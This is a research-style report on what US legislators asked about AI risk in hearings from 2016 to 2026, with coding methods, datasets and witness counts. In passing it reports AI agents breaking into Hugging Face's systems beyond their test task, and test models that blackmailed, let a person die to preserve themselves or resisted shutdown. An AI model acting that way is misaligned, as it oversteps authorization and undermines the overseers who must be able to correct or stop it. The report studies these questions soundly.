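# What legislators ask about AI risk in hearings, 2016 to 2026

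## How a hearing works and the terms this report uses

A congressional hearing is a formal session in which a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate hears statements from invited witnesses and questions them on the record. Committees hold hearings to prepare laws, to check on federal agencies, and sometimes just to learn about a subject most members don't know well. Congress first took up artificial intelligence to learn about it. On November 30, 2016, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", the first congressional hearing solely on AI according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz. On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Between the two, members of Congress questioned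 researchers, executives and officials about jobs, privacy, bias and competition with China, and sometimes about whether people could lose control of AI systems.

Four questions matter for understanding how legislators have dealt with AI risk. Which concepts of AI risk appear in hearings? Do legislators or witnesses introduce them? How do legislators word their questions? Does anyone follow up on a witness's answer, on the day or later? Procedure affects all four because it determines who is in the room, how long each person may speak and what gets published.

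### From invitation to printed record

Only invited witnesses can testify. Before invitations go out, committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the two parties typically settle the list informally, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally want a range of views, but they can invite witnesses who all hold the same view.

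If most of the minority party's members on a committee ask before a hearing ends, they can call witnesses of their own choosing on at least one day. The House adopted this rule after a reform act of 1970, and the Senate has a version too. Members rarely invoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes it as largely a "backstop" because in most hearings the majority invites the minority's witnesses after some negotiation, presumably in part to avoid being forced to hold an extra day. When the minority does use the rule, the chair still sets the date and decides whether the witnesses appear singly or as a panel. So the two parties have largely settled which experts will describe AI's dangers to Congress before any member asks a question.

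Witnesses then file their testimony in writing. Senate rules require it at least a day before the hearing, and committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours before, according to the guide to testimony in the same series, the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees seldom limit the length of these statements, which witnesses summarize briefly when they speak. Before the hearing, staff read the statements and draft questions for members. This makes it hard to trace where an idea came from, because a senator who uses a technical term may have taken it from a staff memo, and the staff may have taken it from the witness who is about to answer.

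The chair and the ranking member (the senior member of the minority) usually open a hearing with statements, and other members may add theirs. At a June 2018 joint hearing of two House subcommittees, covered in the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), five members spoke before the first witness. After the opening statements, witnesses summarize their testimony, commonly in about five minutes each.

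Witnesses do not always testify under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service, most committees rarely swear witnesses in at legislative hearings, though some do so by tradition, and oaths are more common at investigations. An executive's assurance about AI safety may therefore be sworn testimony before one committee but not before another. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, describes witnesses as answering under oath, which is not true of every hearing.

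Members then take turns asking questions. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness, but in practice the five minutes usually cover the whole panel, including its answers, according to *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. If a member spends thirty seconds asking three witnesses one question, each witness has ninety seconds to answer, and no time is left for a second question. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees have adopted their own, in some cases also five minutes per witness.

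Members commonly question witnesses in order of seniority, alternating between the parties, though under an "early bird" rule they go in the order they arrived. A member whose time runs out must wait for another round, if the chair allows one, or hope that a colleague with different questions follows up. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) mentions that members can get extra time by unanimous consent, and that selected members or staff can question witnesses in blocks of up to an hour, split equally between the parties.

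Members who want to ask more can send a question for the record, which the witness answers in writing and the committee usually prints with the transcript. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019), the record of a hearing in December 2017, lists twenty senators as present and statements by eleven of them. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire are not among the eleven, but both sent written questions, Hassan to all five witnesses. Members can also send questions to someone who did not appear at the hearing. A medical emergency kept Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, away from the June 2018 hearing, but Carbonell answered the members' questions afterwards.

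Official transcripts come out two months to two years after a hearing, according to Rudra and colleagues. The record of the December 2017 hearing came out in 2019, while the record of a Senate hearing on September 10, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), was printed about five months later. House transcripts must be substantially verbatim, and speakers may correct only technical, grammatical and typographical errors. Until the official version appears, the evidence consists of video, filed testimony, press reports and rush transcripts. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), for example, came out on the day of a Senate hearing in May 2023, with a warning to check quotations against the video.

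A select committee in the British House of Commons works over a much longer period. It picks a topic, publishes terms of reference and invites written evidence from anyone. It then hears witnesses a few at a time, often over several months. The committee is small, usually with about eleven members. They tend to divide up an agreed line of questioning instead of taking timed turns as members of an American committee would, so one member can question a witness for a while. At the end the committee publishes a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within two months. A US hearing need not produce any document beyond its transcript, and no one is required to reply to it.

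### What counts as a question about control

General AI, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual tasks at human level. Speakers in Congress disagree on the details. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who chaired the June 2018 hearing, used the term for intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks, unlike that of a machine that excels at poker but couldn't park a car. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat at the hearing recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), described it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities and "can take action without human intervention". Of the two definitions, only Krishnamoorthi's includes acting without people, so a question about AGI can also be partly about control, depending on who asks it. An example of a question about general AI is "How many years are we from a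 machine that can do any office job?"

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, defined it slightly more strictly in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), as AI systems "better than the best humans at everything, while also being faster and cheaper". A legislator who asks "Should Congress forbid companies to build a system that outperforms every human expert?" is asking about superintelligence. Whether anyone could control the system is a separate question.

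Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Comstock provided an early example in 2018, asking whether general AI might reach a point "when we will lose control over machines of our own creation". (The question stood in an opening statement, so no witness had to answer it.)

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The question "If your model cheated on its safety tests, how would you find out?" is about misalignment. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot with an unintended aim may be easy to switch off, and people could lose control of a system that does exactly what they asked by handing it so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

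Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends, as in "Could a terrorist use your chatbot to design a virus?" It differs from misalignment in whether a person intended the harm. Liu (2026) reported one case of each in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system steered an attacker toward the control network of a water utility and tried thousands of passwords. This was misuse because a person wanted the break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorization. This was misalignment because the break-in was not part of the task OpenAI had set. Both cases are hacks, so the word "hack" in a senator's question does not show which risk the senator means.

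A control question is a legislator's question about loss of control or misalignment, as distinct from misuse, bias, jobs or competition. A borderline question such as "What happens if China gets to superintelligence first?" is about competition unless the member goes on to ask whether China, or anyone else, could control such a system. A follow-up is any later return to a witness's answer, by the same member or another, including in a written question, a later hearing or a bill.

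### The main US hearings

The Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees industry and science, held the first two hearings in the table below and returned to the subject of AI in 2025. A Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three in 2023 and one in 2024. The titles show a change of mood, from "principles" and "legislating" in 2023 to "winning the AI race" in 2025 and "rogue AI" in 2026.

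The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) lists the five witnesses for 2016. Adkins (2023) covered the November 2023 hearing in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) links to filed testimony from the most recent hearing. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) records a House hearing on September 17, 2025, a week after the Senate's.

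| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 30, 2016 | Senate Commerce, Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness | The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research), Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon), Andrew Futreal (MD Anderson Cancer Center), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Steve Chien (NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory) |
| Dec. 12, 2017 | Senate Commerce, Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet | Digital Decision-Making: The Building Blocks of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | Cindy Bethel (Mississippi State), Daniel Castro (Information Technology and Innovation Foundation), Victoria Espinel (BSA, a software trade group), Dario Gil (IBM), Edward Felten (Princeton) |
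| Feb. 14, March 7 and April 18, 2018 | House Oversight, Subcommittee on Information Technology | Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence, Parts I–III | Among others, Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI), Terah Lyons (Partnership on AI), Jack Clark (OpenAI) |
| June 26, 2018 | House Science, Subcommittees on Research and Technology and on Energy | Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility | Tim Persons (Government Accountability Office), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Fei-Fei Li (AI4ALL); Jaime Carbonell (Carnegie Mellon) in writing only |
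| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| July 25, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley) |
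| Sept. 12, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| Nov. 8, 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The Philosophy of AI: Learning from History, Shaping Our Future | Daron Acemoglu (MIT), Margaret Hu (William & Mary), Shannon Vallor (University of Edinburgh) |
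| Sept. 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (formerly on OpenAI's board), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) |
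| June 25, 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
| Sept. 10, 2025 | Senate Commerce, Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness | AI've Got a Plan: America's AI Action Plan | Michael Kratsios (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy) |
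| Sept. 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks | Chris Painter (METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit), Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Paul Ohm (Georgetown), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) |

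## How hearings are counted and coded

No one has published a full count of the control questions that legislators have asked about AI. Researchers have counted things that are easier to find: how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" comes up, how many witnesses testify, which party a question comes from, and what members have said in public. These counts mostly measure something other than how much legislators worry about AI risk.

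### Mentions and witnesses

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, has long counted mentions of AI in legislatures. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the McKinsey Global Institute searched official records for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Its US source was the Congressional Record, which covers business on the floor of the House and Senate but not hearings. Each event counted once, no matter how many speakers mentioned AI or how often. Even reading out a bill that contained either term could count as an event.

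For Britain and Canada, the researchers counted remarks instead. A British member who brought up AI, gave way to another speaker and then brought it up again counted twice, while a senator would have counted once. The British search also covered committees. In all three countries the search left out the abbreviation "AI", so members who never spelled it out were not counted.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) applied the rule of one count per legislative session to every country. It found 1,557 mentions of AI in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024 across 75 countries and territories, and the 2024 total was more than nine times the 2016 figure. Spain had the most mentions in 2024 with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. The 2025 edition also adjusted its method, so these totals differ slightly from those in earlier editions.

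An additional search of U.S. committee reports, which explain bills or set out findings, found 136 mentions in the 2023–24 Congress, up 84 percent from the previous one. The search did not include hearing transcripts, which are separate documents.

The policy chapter of the newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts witnesses at AI-related congressional hearings instead of mentions: 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The 2017 figure equals the size of a single panel that testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that December. The series starts in 2017, so it misses the first AI hearing.

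This is closer to what happens in committee rooms, and the jump in 2023 is real. But the edition sorts witnesses into twelve subject areas, and loss of control is not one of them. The largest is "general AI governance", with 113 witnesses since 2017, followed by national security and defense, with 74. A witness who warned about superintelligence and one who wanted lighter rules for startups could both be counted under "general AI governance".

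The problem with mentions is worse. A senator who lists artificial intelligence among ten research priorities in a speech about farming adds one to the count, and so does a three-hour Senate debate on whether people could lose control of AI. A ninefold rise since 2016 means that AI comes up in many more sittings than it used to, but questions about risk could have followed almost any trend.

### Transcripts as data

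To count questions, researchers need hearing transcripts divided by speaker. C-QUERI, a dataset by Rudra and colleagues, comes closest to this. It contains every transcript that the government's publishing site offered in April 2022 for the 108th Congress, which began in 2003, through the 117th. It covers 16,130 hearings by 76 committees, with 69,149 witnesses.

The first of the pipeline's two main steps splits each transcript into utterances, meaning whatever one person says before someone else speaks. Committees print speakers' names in different ways, with or without titles, first names or capitals, so the researchers combined BERT, a language model from 2018, with handwritten patterns and lists of the people present. This produced 3,319,386 utterances. The researchers checked 5,000 of them by hand and found that 302 were wrong, mostly because the software had merged the words of two speakers.

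In the second step, another version of BERT sorts utterances into questions and answers. There were no labeled hearings to train it on, so the researchers used 60,756 questions and as many answers from "Ask Me Anything", a Reddit forum where the public questions a guest, plus 2,344 of each from written questions to British ministers. On a hand-labeled sample, the model was right 87 percent of the time. According to the published table, it misclassified 88 of 379 questions but only 11 of 391 answers, which matters for anyone counting questions. It may miss questions partly because members of Congress, more than Reddit users, often make a speech and leave the witness to work out what the question was.

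Rudra and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict a member's party from a question alone. With speakers' names removed, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the more common party. (With the names left in, accuracy rose to 92 percent because the model had learned which politicians belong to which party.) From the witness's answer alone, it was right 55 percent of the time. It could not predict at all whether the questioner was in the majority or the minority.

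The accuracy scores for different committees are hard to compare because the parties' shares of the questions differ. Accuracy was highest for the House Oversight Committee, at 72 percent, and the paper treats that committee as a place where partisan language stands out. But Republicans asked 70 percent of the Oversight questions in the test, so the model did only about two points better than always guessing Republican. It beat the baseline by almost eleven points on the two Veterans' Affairs committees, which the paper describes as more bipartisan. On the Senate Commerce Committee, which held the first AI hearing and several later ones, the model got 61 percent against a baseline of 60.5, so it could hardly distinguish the parties' questions.

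C-QUERI includes hearings on every subject and does not label utterances by topic. Its data cover the period of the early AI hearings, from 2016 to 2018, but end a year before Sam Altman's testimony in May 2023 and the many AI hearings that followed. A researcher could run the same pipeline on later transcripts, but would still have to decide which questions were about control.

*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, from January 1997 to January 2024. The dataset lists 32,697 hearings by 86 committees and has transcripts for 32,435 of them. It uses standardized committee names, identifies subcommittees for 17,507 hearings, and records which members spoke and how many times. Researchers can use it to track a phrase across decades, compare committees, or see which members attend AI hearings without speaking. It does not separate questions from answers, which was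 one of the reasons for building C-QUERI.

CoCoHD covers 2023, but it is probably missing many of that year's hearings because transcripts come out late and committees don't have to publish them. For the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Hiray and colleagues found only a few transcripts from 2023 and none from 2021 or 2022, when the pandemic led to a preference for video.

They also worked through an example on energy, using a method that would carry over to AI risk. They started with the Energy and Commerce Committee's hearings, about two million sentences, and four keywords: fossil, fuel, renewable and energy. Software expanded these to 100 related words, and about 160,000 sentences contained at least one. They sampled 50 of these sentences for each year from 2001 to 2020. Two people labeled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 1,000 sentences, 133 favored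 fossil fuels, 183 opposed them and 393 were neutral. The other 291 had nothing to do with energy policy, although all had passed the keyword filter. They then trained a model on the labels to code the rest.

Even with a carefully built list of keywords, 29 percent of the hits were irrelevant. A search for AI risk would probably do worse, since its obvious keywords, such as "control", "safety" and "alignment", are ordinary words in Congress.

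### Sorting speech by subject

No study appears to have coded the questions in AI hearings from 2016 to 2025, by hand or with a topic model (a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together). The closest study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), sorts testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 into themes, covering 21 witnesses and about 15 hours.

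*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) used tools that could support a larger study, applying them to hearings on abortion and genetically modified organisms. The researchers kept any hearing in which a seed word appeared at least three times, ran a topic model on its statements to find more keywords, and then kept hearings with more than ten keyword hits. They then gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the first 3,000 words of each remaining hearing and asked whether it was mainly about the issue. That left 26 hearings on abortion and 14 on modified organisms, with about 10,000 statements in total. Applied to AI, the method would produce a list of hearings, and no agreed list exists yet. But it would leave out any hearing that spent ten minutes on AI risk and was mainly about something else.

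The biggest coded study outside the United States is about jobs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They searched in many languages for speeches on AI and work, and had a language model code what each speaker thought AI would do to workers and what they wanted done. Calls to invest in AI and speed up its adoption made up 55 percent of the proposed responses, regulation and restriction 22 percent, training 21 percent and compensation for workers 2 percent. Radical left parties wanted restriction most. The radical right, whose voters include many workers exposed to automation, joined the mainstream right in favoring adoption.

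Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work made up less than one percent of all speeches. The study does not measure concern about loss of control. A call for a moratorium would fall under "regulation and restriction" only if the speaker connected it with work.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers legislators' public statements in general, not only those made in hearings. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model with web search, to look up the statements of every current member of Congress. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored each member from those statements on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The project cost about $300.

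Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. Of the 21 the post names, seven were mainly concerned about China, not safety. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Taking AGI seriously didn't follow party lines, but most of the members with the highest scores for worry about humanity were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

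The author acknowledges that summarizing people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians change their minds, that the scores are noisy, and that AI wrote much of the code with little checking. But the author compared many of the quotes with their sources and found few errors. One reader who works in politics added that a member's statements can differ from the member's beliefs and votes.

The survey has another limitation for studying hearings: it covers speeches, interviews and posts as well as hearings, and it scores people rather than questions. A senator who often writes about superintelligence may ask only about chip exports in a five-minute turn at a hearing.

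### One hearing, coded turn by turn

The June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party makes a good test. It lasted 100 minutes, its three witnesses all raised serious dangers, and fourteen members asked questions, seven from each party. The coding rule is this:

1. Treat each member's turn as one unit, and leave out opening statements.
2. Read each question together with the sentences that lead up to it. Ignore the answer.
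3. Give each question one subject: competition with China (including chips, energy and Chinese models), government policy, misuse and weapons, jobs and costs, control, or other.
4. Choose control if the question, or the lead-up to it, describes loss of control or misalignment.
5. If a person may have planted the behavior on purpose, do not choose control.

The lead-up to a question has to count as part of it because some questions can't be understood on their own. For example, one member's whole question about a model that had tried blackmail in a test was "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

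| Member | Subjects, in the order asked | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | Harmful content from a Chinese chatbot; data and chips for China; what Claude can infer from a diary; a test in which a model let a person die | 1 |
| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling and exports; Cold War lessons; immigration | 0 |
| Carson (D) | Information warfare | 0 |
| LaHood (R) | A moratorium on state AI laws | 0 |
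| Dunn (R) | Blackmail by a model in a test; "sleeper" behavior in Chinese models; mistakes Congress might make; red lines for China | 1 |
| Moulton (D) | State AI laws; international norms for AI, especially in war | 0 |
| Johnson (R) | Data centers abroad; whether safety slows the United States down | 0 |
| Torres (D) | Chinese chipmaking; the Manhattan Project as a model; energy; export controls | 0 |
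| Hinson (R) | Working with allies; conflicts of interest at Anthropic; espionage | 0 |
| Brown (D) | Jobs and training | 0 |
| Nunn (R) | Readiness for cyberattacks; competing with China | 0 |
| Tokuda (D) | Agency budgets; who pays for infrastructure; states losing control of their AI | 3 |
| Moran (R) | How to win the race; electricity; AI that does AI research | 1 |
| Khanna (D) | Mandatory testing; jobs | 0 |

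Four of the fourteen members, two from each party, asked a total of six control questions. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked three of them in the last seconds of a turn and requested written answers. Eight members asked about competition with China, five about government policy, three about jobs and costs, and three about misuse and weapons. Most turns covered more than one subject. The transcript's line numbers give a rough measure of time. The control questions, with their lead-ups and answers, take up about 115 of the roughly 1,270 lines of questioning, or 9 percent.

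The question from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the hardest to code. Moran said that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", then asked how the United States could make the most of automated AI research while keeping China from getting the same capability. The question is about competition, but rule 4 counts it because Moran led up to it with a worry about control. Someone who judged only the question itself would take Moran off the list.

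Raja Krishnamoorthi's question is also arguable. He asked a witness only to confirm a published test result, in which a model had let a fictional person die to save itself. The question counts because the model's developer had not intended that behavior, and the rule doesn't require a question to seek new information. Neal Dunn's question about "sleeper" models doesn't count. He asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another, which a Chinese developer could build in deliberately.

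Seth Moulton asked for norms to limit the extreme cases in which AI becomes dangerous, and Ro Khanna asked about mandatory checks on "high-risk" applications. Either of them may have been thinking of loss of control, but neither said so, and Moulton had just been talking about autonomous weapons in the hands of adversaries. Including both would raise the count from four members to six, while leaving out Moran and Krishnamoorthi would lower it to two. Hiray and colleagues had a second coder check their energy sentences, but no second coder has checked these choices, and one might well disagree about Moran.

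A keyword search would have been a poor way to find questions about controlling AI. Three members, Dunn, Tokuda and Ritchie Torres of New York, used the terms AGI, ASI or superintelligence in their turns. Torres wanted the country to pursue superintelligence with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and did not ask whether anyone could control it. Krishnamoorthi and Moran asked control questions without using any of the three terms. Searching for "control" would not have helped, since members used the word more often about exports.

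The tally can also be used to check the survey of members' statements. The survey's 21 names include Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran, though by its own account its verdict on Tokuda rests on very few statements. Dunn, who opened a turn by bringing up an AI that resisted being switched off, is not on the list.

*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called this hearing "very AGI-pilled" and described a level of awareness among lawmakers that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". It quoted or mentioned seven members, including all four who asked control questions. But its quotation from Krishnamoorthi comes from his opening statement, not from a question. Its quotation from Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", led up to a question about data centers overseas.

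The newsletter Transformer acknowledged that the hearing was mostly about beating China but said that safety got real attention, and the tally supports both points. Five of the fourteen turns count as serious about AGI if the category covers every turn that included a control question or named AGI or superintelligence.

That is not enough to call it the most AGI-serious hearing Congress had held up to then, because no one has coded the earlier hearings by the same rule. The obvious rival is the Senate hearing of July 2023, where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control, testified. Transformer itself pointed to the spring of 2023 as an earlier moment when Washington had seemed to wake up, and conceded that its sense that this time was different might be wishful thinking.

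## Who is invited to testify

The choice of witnesses limits which risks legislators can get informed answers about. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee invited Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell to testify in July 2023, and both warned about loss of control. Senators may ask any witness about any danger, but the head of a broadcasters' association is unlikely to have much to say about misalignment. The choice of witnesses probably also affects which risks members ask about, since staff use the witnesses' written statements when drafting questions.

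### Three ideas in six hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyzes testimony from the Judiciary subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings, held while Democrats controlled the Senate. Three hearings covered general AI rules, one covered journalism, one covered election deepfakes, and one covered the views of people who had worked in the industry.

Leach first listed all the witnesses with their affiliations and sorted them into categories such as technology industry, academia, media, government and civil society. She then marked passages in the 15 hours of testimony, each one to six lines long and most about three, and grouped them into broad themes. As she coded, she wrote memos on what shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings.

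The search drew on two older works. Steven Lukes argued that power often works unseen, by shaping what people believe their interests are. Langdon Winner argued that early ideas about a technology affect how society governs it. One of Winner's examples was a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Many people dismissed its critics as enemies of progress.

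Leach found three shared understandings. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the subcommittee that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. In July Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed the same two goals among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

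The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said there was no way to put it back. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Dally wanted to preserve the American lead. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

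According to Leach, the claims that AI will cure cancer, that nobody can stop it and that it embodies American values all rest on speculation and help the industry. The first makes AI's present harms seem acceptable, the second makes limits seem pointless, and the third makes critics seem un-American. She thinks these claims hide harms that include discrimination, false outputs, energy use and environmental damage.

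### Counting the witnesses

Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and later that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight are labeled only "tech industry". Bengio, Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell have that label and another, and Helen Toner and William Saunders are listed as formerly in the industry. The other eight are four academics, three people from the media business and one state official.

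Industry supplied 8, 11 or 13 of the 21 witnesses (38, 52 or 62 percent), depending on who counts as industry. None of these counts matches the figure of 10 of 16. The closest match is the first five hearings, where 10 of 17 witnesses have the label, so the figure may date from before the sixth hearing.

"Overwhelmingly" is too strong for any of these counts. Industry witnesses are a majority only if Bengio, a university professor who asked senators to require licenses for AI developers, is counted as one. Three of the eight witnesses with only the industry label ran startups and testified about deepfakes, and the label puts them in the same category as Microsoft.

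The appendix better supports a different complaint, that civil society was largely absent. Only one witness in Leach's civil society category, David Evan Harris, appears there, and his affiliation is listed as a former one. No union, civil rights group or environmental group testified at any of the six hearings. If senators heard little about biased lending or data centers' water use, the witness list may explain why better than what the industry said.

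No published count by affiliation seems to cover AI hearings before 2023 or after 2024, but a rough count is possible from the witness lists. The table below sorts witnesses by where they worked when they testified. It covers the hearings of November 2016, December 2017 and June 2018, Leach's six, four from May to September 2025, and the "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026. One of the 2025 hearings, held by a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on May 21, had one witness each from the AI Now Institute, the R Street Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and the investment firm General Catalyst, according to Hendrix.

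| Hearings | Witnesses | Companies and trade groups | Universities and hospitals | Think tanks and other nonprofits | Government and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 (three) | 13 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023–2024 (six) | 21 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 (four) | 12 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| September 30, 2026 (one) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The first row counts OpenAI's Greg Brockman twice as a company witness, although OpenAI was still a nonprofit. The second row counts the three media witnesses as company witnesses and two former employees of AI companies as "other".

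These numbers cover only some of the hearings and are too small to establish a trend. No academics appear in 2025 partly because of which hearings were selected. For example, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee that September, along with Adam Thierer of R Street and David Bray of the Stimson Center. According to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, all three were witnesses for the Republican majority and argued that federal law should override state rules on AI. Thierer had also testified in May.

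A witness's employer doesn't determine which risks they raise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators in July 2023 that autonomous models might one day threaten humanity, and Anthropic's witness in June 2025 also raised serious dangers. The subject of the hearing probably matters more. A hearing on whether to override state laws needs witnesses with opinions about those laws, so members who want to discuss loss of control have to bring it up themselves.

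### Whether witnesses change senators' minds

Leach's larger claim is that the industry shaped how senators understand AI. Her coding can show that company witnesses and senators expressed similar ideas in the same series of hearings, but it is much harder to show that the senators got those ideas from the witnesses, especially given the dates.

Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023, before Dally used it in September. Coons also spoke in May, before Dally remarked on the American lead and before Rijul Gupta, a startup executive at the fifth hearing, warned against copying China's approach to regulation. Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM appeared with Coons, but the remarks Leach quotes from them are about protecting innovation, not China.

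Some of Leach's quotations also read differently in the official record of the July 2023 hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Leach cites Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as an example of AI nationalism and links it to a hands-off approach. Klobuchar said it before any witness had spoken, while calling for guardrails so that the United States would not simply defer to other countries.

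Leach also quotes Russell's estimate that general AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, to show that people outside the industry also believed in the benefits. Russell's next sentence was about Alan Turing's warning that machines could be expected to take control.

Leach is only partly right that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal said that a pause wasn't going to happen, but on the same day proposed licenses for high-risk development, outside audits and a new agency with enforcement powers. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, used much of an opening statement to attack the power of Google, Microsoft and Meta.

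Catastrophic risk is not among the three shared understandings, even though it was a main subject of the July hearing. Leach's method may explain this, because she was looking for ideas that relied on visions of technological progress or on the industry's framing of the public interest. That kind of search can find the industry's ideas, but it can't show how common they were compared with others. She doesn't report the number of passages per theme or a second coder. Her study is good evidence that these ideas came up, but weak evidence that they dominated.

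The July hearing offers mixed evidence on whether talk about the future crowds out present harms. Amodei mentioned bias, privacy and misinformation in a single clause and spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. Russell listed bias and effects on employment before turning to the problem of control. But Blumenthal's first question to all three witnesses was about the 2024 election. Hawley put into the record a Wall Street Journal article on the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT takes on workers, and Leach herself counts the treatment of such workers among the industry's harms.

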